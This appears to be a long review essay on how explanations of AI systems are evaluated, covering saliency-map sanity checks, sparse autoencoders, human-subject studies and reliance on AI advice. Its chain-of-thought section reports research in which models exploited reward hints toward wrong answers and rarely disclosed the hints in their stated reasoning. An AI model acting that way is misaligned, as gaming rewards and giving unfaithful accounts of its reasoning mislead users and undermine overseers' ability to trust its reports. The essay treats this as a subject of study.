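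Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their heatmaps stayed almost the same when the weights were random. GradCAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel. With Integrated Gradients, people could still make out the shape of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised much of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird's outline came from the photograph, since the method multiplies the network's sensitivity by the pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that has no access to the network, and got pictures much like some of the heatmaps.

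These tests can only rule methods out, because a heatmap that changes with the weights may still be wrong. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions whether the tests can do even that reliably, since the results depend on the images. In its tasks, each image contains several objects, but only one determines the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced visibly different heatmaps for a random network, so it passed. It seems safer to say that Guided Backpropagation failed on particular images than that it is useless.

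In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. A random model has learned nothing, so a high score cannot show that the features reflect something the model learned.

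In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the model. In one variant, the directions that represent features had to stay close to their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. At editing specific facts in the model's output, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

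They also made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, even though they reproduced the activations fairly well. The fourth recovered 43%, and it recovered almost all of the features in an easier version of the test where every feature was equally common. So sparse autoencoders can find real features under the right conditions, but the standard scores don't measure whether they have. The artificial activations were also built as sums of separate features, and nobody has established that activations in language models have this structure.

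### When methods and measurements disagree

One way to check an explanation is to run a second method and see whether it agrees. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared popular attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, on the same predictions. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, their order, and whether a feature counted for or against the output. Practitioners often resolved these conflicts with makeshift rules, such as going with a favourite method. Methods can disagree without either being wrong, as the two versions of SHAP show. Nor does agreement prove that both are right, since in the noise example both versions gave the larger score to the feature with no information about the target. Haufe and colleagues add that people can exploit such weaknesses to produce deliberately misleading explanations.

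A better check would measure faithfulness directly. The most common approach is to remove features, starting with those with the highest scores, and see how quickly the model's predictions get worse. If the explanation picked out the features that matter, the predictions should get worse fast. The other main approach is to use data in which researchers have put the relevant information in a known place, such as a pattern in one part of an image, and measure how much the explanation overlaps with that region.

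The lender's duplicate entries show that the effect of removing a feature depends on how it is removed. If a researcher replaces the bank's entry with its average, the output changes, but if she does the same to the bureau's entry, it doesn't. This supports the scores of 0.5 and 0. But some researchers retrain the model after removing a feature, so that it doesn't face unfamiliar inputs. Without the bank's entry, the retrained model would use the bureau's entry and do just as well as before, so by this test neither entry matters.

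In the noise example, the two main approaches contradict each other. The removal test checks what the model uses. Setting x₂ to 0 leaves only x₁ = −1, and the model gets the answer wrong, so by this test SHAP was right to give x₂ a high score. An overlap test checks where the data contain information about the target. Only x₁ contains any, so this test would treat x₁ as the relevant region and count the score for x₂ as an error.

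An accurate model doesn't always use the intended information, though overlap tests usually assume it does. A model might classify X-rays by a hospital's watermark, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted the watermark would get a poor score. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by simulating both the data and the classifier, so they knew exactly what the classifier relied on. They list further problems with removal tests, whose results can depend on how researchers alter the features and on which class the model predicted. Haufe and colleagues warn that with so many measures to choose from, developers can pick the one that makes their method look good.

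Researchers nevertheless rely on these measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model review 617 papers on XAI from three leading machine learning conferences. By the model's count, 56% claimed to have evaluated faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, eight had not checked faithfulness or had simply assumed it, and fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

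### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached the answer. Researchers can test whether it is complete by asking the same question with and without a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

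In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic ran this test with multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to do this almost every time, but in most of these tasks it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

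Both models date from early 2025, so these percentages may not apply to newer ones. The test is also hard, because following a hint takes no reasoning and the model doesn't need to write about it. When a model can solve a problem only by writing out intermediate steps, the text is more likely to contain what led to the answer. But readers would most want to know about influences like the professor's remark, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention them can look sound.

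Checking a chain of thought against the inside of the model is also difficult. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* used sparse autoencoders and found a poor match between a model's stated reasons and its active features. This could mean that the stated reasons were unfaithful or that the autoencoder had found the wrong features. The test with hints avoids this problem because the researchers know what they changed.

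### When part of the picture is enough

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that nobody needs a complete account of a model. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that any explanation presented as reflecting a model must be consistent with the model, or at least with the behaviour being explained. An explanation can meet this requirement while covering very little of the model. If the applicant with the missed payment asks whether correcting the bureau's entry would change the bank's decision, the marginal score of 0 correctly indicates that it wouldn't, even though the score doesn't show that the two entries always agree.

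The impossibility theorem is compatible with this reply. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. In their experiments, they found the correct answers by making 20 altered copies of each case for each feature. Anyone who can run the model can do the same, and may not need an attribution method to answer such specific questions.

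This works only if the right question is asked. Testing one feature at a time would miss the earlier case, in which either of two faults is enough for a penalty. An answer about one applicant may not hold for the next. It also may not hold outside the model. Haufe and colleagues warn that a change that improves a model's output may not improve the outcome the model predicts, so a patient can get a lower risk score without becoming healthier. An applicant usually can't run the bank's model herself, so she depends on the bank to choose the question and report the answer.

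## Whether the explanation makes people understand the system

An applicant may not understand a bank's explanation of its decision, even if the explanation is accurate. Researchers usually test understanding with forward simulation, in which people predict the system's output for a given input. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which people see one case with its output and explanation, then predict what the system would do with an altered version. For example, a refused applicant might try to predict whether the bank would have approved a smaller loan.

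### Heatmaps of known correctness

Baer and colleagues simulated their classifier, so they could decide exactly how correct each explanation was. Their 200 participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, looked at wavy lines and predicted whether an AI system would put each in class A or class B. Every line wandered up and down at random for 200 points. Somewhere along it, the researchers had added a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide. The random part had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed help to find the one that mattered. A heatmap helped by colouring a stretch of the line. Participants still had to discover that they should check the coloured stretch for a peak or a valley, so the heatmap didn't reveal the class.

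For about a quarter of the participants, the coloured stretch matched the location of the added feature, apart from some noise. For the rest, Baer and colleagues shifted it so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the feature. Everyone practised on 20 lines, seeing the system's answer after each prediction, and then classified 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .50.

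| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a drop of .10 (two extra mistakes in 20 lines) or more.

The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The 85% group scored .066 lower on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017, so the true effect could be three extra mistakes in 20 lines or none. The lack of a significant difference does not show that 85% is good enough, because Baer and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out a drop of .10, and they could not. Real explanation methods may well differ by amounts like the gap between 85% and 100%, and the experiment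 leaves open whether such differences matter to users.

The averages combine people who learned the rule with people who did not. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, a score that guessing would produce about once in 170 attempts. Most of the others stayed close to chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who learned the rule, most likely because it became harder to discover. A heatmap that is 70% correct still covers most of the peak, so someone who already knew the rule could probably have used it. But only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose above chance on average during practice.

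Even in that group, only 14 people named the right rule, although mentioning local peaks or valleys was enough. Of the 23 accurate predictors, 12 named the right rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have known more than they could put into words, since the shape of a wavy line is hard to describe. Others seem to have missed the purpose of the heatmap. Across the four groups, 23 people wrote only about the coloured areas, not the line underneath.

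The artificial task left participants with no prior knowledge to fall back on and made the heatmaps look alike in every group, so the differences in participants' accuracy came from how correct the heatmaps were. But the experiment used no actual AI model. "85% correct" here means 85% overlap with a known region, and nobody knows how that compares with the faithfulness score of a SHAP explanation. Real explanation methods also make errors other than sideways shifts, and real models follow more complicated rules. Because every group had a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether a 70% correct heatmap is useless or worse than none.

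The exact figures therefore don't apply to loan letters. Accurate explanations of real systems probably also fail to help many educated readers understand those systems, although loan applicants at least know what income and debt are.

### Where explanations helped

Earlier experiments compared real explanation methods with no explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to isolate the effect of the explanations. Some previous studies had shown people the explanation of the same case they had to predict, which makes the test too easy because a LIME explanation includes the model's estimated probability, which gives away the answer. Hase and Bansal's 32 students first studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted the outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and made another round of predictions.

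One model predicted from personal records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and another classified film reviews as positive or not. The students received one of five kinds of explanation: LIME scores, if-then rules, a series of small edits leading to a counterfactual, a similar stored example (a prototype), or a combination of these.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six kinds of heatmap in experiments with 1,150 people. Participants studied images with a classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for new images shown without heatmaps. One classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass, and ignored the animal. Another sorted leaves that non-experts can hardly tell apart. The third was a general image classifier that had misclassified half of the images in that experiment.

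| Experiment | Model's task | Accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Income from personal records | 71% | LIME +11.3, others +0.3 to +5.3 |
| | Film reviews | 63% | −1.9 to +3.8 |
| Colin and colleagues | Wolf or husky | 63% | +5.0 to +21.2 |
| | Leaves | 79% | +0.9 to +7.7 |
| | General images, half misclassified | 59% | −4.7 to +3.8 |

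(The rows for Hase and Bansal combine forward and counterfactual simulation. Those for Colin and colleagues give the third and last session.)

Of Hase and Bansal's results in the table, only LIME's gain on the income records was statistically significant. When they instead separated the two kinds of test, no method significantly improved forward simulation, but prototypes improved counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. However, prototypes need a model that classifies cases by their similarity to stored examples, so a bank couldn't add them to its existing model. These gains may also have been luck, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about one would look significant by chance. Colin and colleagues add that the same students always worked without explanations first, so practice could have contributed to any improvement.

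The gains for wolves and huskies were much larger, up to 21 points with GradCAM. In this task, knowing where to look was almost enough, because anyone who saw the heatmap highlight the snow could guess the rule. With the misclassified images, a heatmap might cover a dog's head without showing whether the ears, the fur or the shape of the muzzle mattered. Colin and colleagues found that the difficulty of telling what a heatmap highlighted predicted its failures better than faithfulness scores did. The participants who had to find the peaks and valleys faced the same difficulty.

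Something similar may explain why LIME helped with income records but not with film reviews. A score for education also helps with the next person's record, but a score for the word "dazzling" helps only if the next review contains it.

Showing people the model itself can also help them understand it if it is small enough. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) compared two models that estimated apartment prices, one using two features and the other eight. The models gave similar estimates for most of the test apartments. People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites a 2025 experiment by Limpijankit and colleagues on text generated by language models, in which explanations helped more with tasks that require a skill than with those that require knowledge.

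### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

An applicant usually has a question that the explanation may not answer. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied what people do when it doesn't. They trained a neural network on credit data and presented it as a system for scoring requests to raise a credit card limit. Nine people without training in machine learning examined three explanations of one applicant's score: SHAP scores, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied. No single explanation could answer all four of the researchers' questions, but the participants rarely noticed. They assumed something about how the explanation worked and based their answer on that.

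Four of the nine thought that SHAP scores showed which way to change a feature. One of them reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values were too low and should be raised. By that logic, the German applicant whose 48-month repayment period counted against approval should have asked for a longer one. Seven people thought the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones for the original score. All nine judged a feature's importance by the size or shape of its curve and assumed that the curves also held for other applicants.

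Xuan and colleagues tested 316 people online, giving each either SHAP scores or curves. Six of the ten test questions could not be answered from the explanation, and the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only SHAP scores and a brief note about them answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. People with curves recognised 16.4%. Some may have had doubts and given their best guess anyway, since tests seldom contain so many questions without an answer. But they could have chosen "cannot tell" on every question, and an applicant who acts on a wrong guess can waste months.

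More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. When the nine interviewees saw all three explanations side by side, they had all the information they needed, but they often stuck to a favourite and treated the others as confirmation. A chatbot worked better if it pointed out why an explanation couldn't answer a person's question and then supplied an explanation that could. People who had practised with this chatbot later recognised, without its help, 65.7% of the unanswerable questions about SHAP scores and 60.6% of those about curves. Those who had practised with a version that only pointed out the limits recognised 49.7% and 34.3%.

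People in the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may explain part of the improvement. They may also have picked up a habit of answering "cannot tell", although that would have lowered their scores on the answerable questions, and people who had used the full chatbot did better on those too.

Readers can misunderstand an explanation even earlier if they don't know what a feature means. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan refusal that cites low "income" and low "character". An applicant knows what income is, but she can only guess what the bank recorded as her character.

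### Feeling that one understands

People also tend to think they understand more than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues observed this with AI explanations in 2021, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). People, especially non-experts, overrated their understanding of the system after seeing inadequate explanations of individual outputs. They lowered their ratings after taking a test.

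The experiment with wavy lines shows a similar gap. When heatmaps were 70% and 55% correct, participants' predictions were barely better than guesses, yet 40% and 37% of them, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed. Baer and colleagues found little link between participants' ratings and their accuracy except in that last group, where it was weak to moderate. Hase and Bansal likewise found that students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them in counterfactual simulation.

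If people can't tell whether an explanation has helped them, they may be content with one that contains nothing useful. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues found in 1978 that people would accept an uninformative excuse if the request was small. Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran two experiments comparing useful explanations of AI systems with placebo explanations, which are similarly uninformative.

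*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes the smaller experiment, in which people practised chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group received only the recommendations. Another also read placebo explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", while a third read useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved puzzles without help. Scores were higher for puzzles solved quickly and in few moves, and averaged 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after placebos and 0.110 after none. Only the difference between useful and placebo explanations was significant. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. The evidence is fairly weak because only 20 to 25 people remained in each group after the researchers discarded unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts.

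*Beyond Satisfaction* tested 189 people in the United States, in three groups of 63. Participants chose the age at which hypothetical people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age after choosing. The placebo group also read, for example, that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits. The group with useful explanations read that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Ten test cases followed without explanations, and participants could earn a bonus for accuracy.

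In the test, people were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after placebos. Useful explanations led to significantly smaller errors and higher bonuses than placebos. They also led to significantly higher bonuses than no explanation, but the difference in error was not significant (p = .07). Shymanski and colleagues report that people given useful explanations did better than both other groups on objective measures, but this holds only for the bonus. The placebo group performed about as well as the group without explanations, and the researchers could rule out all but small differences between them.

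People were nevertheless equally satisfied with the program whether it gave them useful explanations or placebos. It is less clear whether they noticed that the useful explanations taught them more, because their ratings of how much the explanations helped did not differ significantly but were not close enough to count as equal. People who made smaller errors tended to be more satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39) and to think more highly of the explanations (r = −0.32). Shymanski and colleagues suspect that people were judging their own performance rather than the quality of what they had read.

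Neither experiment tested whether people understood an AI model. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and people learned chess tactics and pension rules from them. This may be partly why the useful explanations worked. "People with long lifespans should file later" is a general rule that someone can apply to the next case, whereas a heatmap leaves people to work out the rule for themselves. Colin and colleagues also tested placebos, giving one group heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier. In the task with wolves and huskies, this group did no better than people who saw no heatmaps.

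### What people bring to an explanation

In the chess experiment, the rest of the screen blurred for a moment whenever an explanation appeared, which the researchers think may have annoyed people. Outside an experiment, people can ignore an explanation. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by considering whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. A loan officer who believes the model is usually right sees little point in reading its explanations, and a refused applicant may put away the letter explaining the decision because it upsets her.

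Beretta and Rinzivillo offer an argument but no data of their own. If they are right, experiments probably overestimate how much people learn from explanations in everyday use, because researchers pay participants and screen out inattentive ones. But someone who needs a loan has more reason to study a letter about it than an online worker has to study wavy lines in an experiment.

People combine an explanation with what they already believe. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) separates three things a person might understand: the rule the model follows, the task itself, and when the model is wrong. People with no intuitions about the task can still learn the model's rule from an explanation, but they can't learn about the task or spot the model's errors. Suppose an explanation shows that a model refused a loan because of the applicant's shoe size. The loan officer recognises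 this as a fault only because she already knows that shoe size has nothing to do with repaying debts. Someone without that knowledge would learn only that the model uses shoe size.

Intuitions can also mislead people. A doctor, for example, might mistake a model's sensible use of age for a fault. Intuitions complicate experiments too, because people may predict an image classifier's output by recognising the animal, without having learned anything from the heatmap. Baer and colleagues used wavy lines to prevent this, but participants then lacked the knowledge that people need to notice a model's mistakes. The simulated system also never made any mistakes.

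## Whether explanations improve decisions made with AI advice

A bank has a loan officer review its model's recommendations largely so that she can catch the model's mistakes. An explanation is supposed to help her do this. When the model recommends refusing a loan, she can check the reason given, then refuse the loan if the reason is sound or overrule the model if it makes no sense. If she could reliably tell right advice from wrong this way, she would make fewer mistakes than either she or the model would make alone.

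### Reliance in numbers

Suppose a decision has only two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right, a the share of right advice that people follow, and b the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

overreliance = b

underreliance = 1 − a

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

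If people working alone are right in a share h of cases, the team achieves complementary performance when

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b) > the larger of p and h

In an invented example, an AI advises people on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, people follow 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice. Adding explanations makes the advice more convincing and raises these rates to 98% and 95%.

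| | Without explanation | With explanation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 76 | 78.4 | 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 79.4 | 80 |

With the explanation, people catch half as many of the AI's errors as before, and the AI would still do better without them. A researcher who compared only the team's accuracy with and without the explanation would report that it helped. To beat the AI, people have to catch more errors than they introduce by rejecting good advice. In 100 decisions with the explanation, they catch 1 error and introduce 1.6. If the explanation had led people to follow right advice more often but left them following wrong advice 90% of the time, the team would have scored 80.4, slightly better than the AI.

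Measured this way, overreliance includes agreement by people who would have made the same mistake without the AI. When there are two options, even someone who ignores the advice and guesses will agree with about half of the wrong recommendations.

Fok and Weld raise another difficulty in *In Search of Verifiability*. A model can make the same prediction for two identical loan applications, and one borrower may repay while the other defaults. Judged by outcomes, a loan officer who follows the model both times has relied on it appropriately once and overrelied once, although she had no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to call her reliance appropriate if she follows the model whenever it can be expected to do better than she would. That is fairer to her, but it requires estimating how well she and the model would each do on that kind of application, and most experiments only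 count outcomes.

### An AI no better than the people it advises

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of them the AI alone would have done even better. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with a model's help, but the model was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much better than the people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

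Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or by one of the researchers. For logic questions, it was a short written argument. Some participants also saw an explanation for the runner-up answer, either every time or only when the AI was unsure. On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by always following the AI.

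In all three tasks, the teams of people and AI were more accurate than either alone. On beer reviews, for example, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any task. With highlights for the recommended answer, accuracy on beer reviews was 88%.

On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, since people who saw highlights did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it fail. (Participants found out after each answer whether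 it was correct.)

The explanations would have looked better if judged by participants' opinions. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's highlights, with a counterargument when the AI was unsure, said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

After this experiment, researchers could no longer treat an improvement over unaided people as evidence that an explanation had helped anyone catch errors, because the recommendation alone might have produced all of it. Some later studies separate the effects of the recommendation and the explanation within a single decision. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the prediction and its explanation in separate stages. Explanations written by language models can have the same drawback as highlights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive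 and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they increased reliance, mostly on wrong predictions, and hardly changed accuracy.

### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest conventional review of such experiments. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

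The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that shared a design, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the hotel reviews, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, below the AI's own 73%. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

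In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both and more to how people and AI divide the work. This goes further than their evidence, because they were mostly comparing different experiments, and helpful explanations may have cancelled out harmful ones. They suspect that an explanation's effect depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to their review, argues that experiments should also test how people learn when they work with AI.

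*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) found that people whose AI explained its advice did better than people without AI, but only slightly better than people whose AI gave no explanation. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the small average benefit may be an overestimate.

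Vaccaro and her colleagues have since built a review that AI agents keep up to date. It covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. In the October 2026 version, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the agents had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Overall, people again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

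This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But accuracy also rose in the worked example, even though people caught fewer errors. The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways. They treat the result as a hypothesis to test in new experiments. They checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

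Some experiments have found clear benefits. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 people without medical training classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. They report that explanations improved the participants' performance. Such results are compatible with a small average effect if explanations help only under certain conditions.

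### Answers that are easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can improve decisions only if it helps people check the AI's answer. For example, suppose an AI answers that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. She can then accept the answers that pass and work only on the mazes where the AI has failed.

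Even a poor AI can be useful if the person using it can tell when it is right. Fok and Weld imagine someone who identifies 80% of images correctly and has an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she always recognizes the AI's correct answers, she accepts those and solves the rest herself, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

The same kind of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible. Small changes to a task can also matter. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path drawn to one exit proves little, since a person would need to see the shortest path to each. The logic questions in Bansal and colleagues'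 experiment may have had this problem, because an argument for one answer doesn't rule out a better argument for another.

Fok and Weld compared their idea with 29 tasks from published experiments. In 21, the explanation did not let people check the answer, and the team did not achieve complementary performance, which means doing better than either the person or the AI alone. In five, people could check the answer, and the team did achieve it. In the other three, including both of Bansal and colleagues' types of task, the team achieved it with or without explanations.

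This is a very good fit, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement. The five successes were all mazes or question-answering tasks, which may have other things in common. Results that are not on the list are a better test of the idea. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, report that heatmaps improved experts' performance in visual inspection. This seems to fit, because a heatmap shows inspectors where to look, and they can often see for themselves whether anything is wrong there.

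An explanation cannot let a loan officer verify an AI's advice, because nobody can check on the day of the decision whether an applicant will repay. The officer can check the facts in the file, such as a payslip, but of two applicants with identical files, one may repay and the other default. An explanation can sometimes expose an obvious fault in the model, but Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. The model can be wrong for a plausible reason, so the officer doesn't notice the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead her to reject good advice.

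They conclude that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets people check the answer. If the AI found the way out of the maze by some other method and drew the path afterwards, the path would still prove that a way out exists. An unfaithful explanation can therefore help someone make a decision, even where a faithful one that only lists the model's weights may not.

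### Whether checking is worth the effort

People who can check an AI's answer may still not do so. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer. Overreliance should therefore fall when an explanation makes checking much easier or when the reward for a correct answer is larger.

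An experiment tested the claim about effort by giving 340 participants mazes with four possible exits. With four options, someone who guesses agrees with only a quarter of the wrong advice. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Half of the participants saw only the exit it recommended, and the other half also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

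In small mazes, 10 squares by 10, the path made no difference to overreliance. People could easily solve these mazes, so the path hardly saved them any work. In mazes of 50 by 50, the path reduced overreliance. It also increased accuracy there, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned the accuracy analysis in advance.

Another 170 people received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". In medium and large mazes, they overrelied more than people who saw the path drawn. Their overreliance was no different from that of people with no explanation, presumably because following the directions square by square was tedious.

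The drawn path revealed the AI's mistakes in mazes of every size, but it reduced overreliance only in the largest. Being able to check an answer is therefore not enough to reduce overreliance. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument, since they also say that an explanation has to make checking easier.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted that the path would reduce overreliance in medium mazes (25 by 25), but it didn't. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. That may be true, but the theory does not specify in advance how hard a task must be, so almost any result could be made to fit.

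The idea helps explain Bansal and colleagues' results. Participants needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, and they still had to read the rest of it when some words were highlighted. But the mazes were designed so that an error would appear as a line through a wall, and SHAP scores have no comparable sign of an error. The participants also received a fixed payment with no bonus for accuracy. A loan officer has more reason to get a decision right, though she may also have many more applications to review.

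### Making people think first

Another way to get people to check AI advice is to make it harder to accept without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Some people had to make their own decision before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it.

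The 199 participants included in the analysis had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how well participants did at picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Explained advice shown at once | Explained advice with forced thinking |
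|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance and more than tripled the share who chose correctly when the AI was wrong. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, and no group came close to the AI's 75%.

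The reason is that the forced groups caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its good advice. The AI was right about roughly 75% of the meals, and the formula for team accuracy implies that people's accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing would still be worthwhile if the errors people caught were especially serious, such as a missed cancer.

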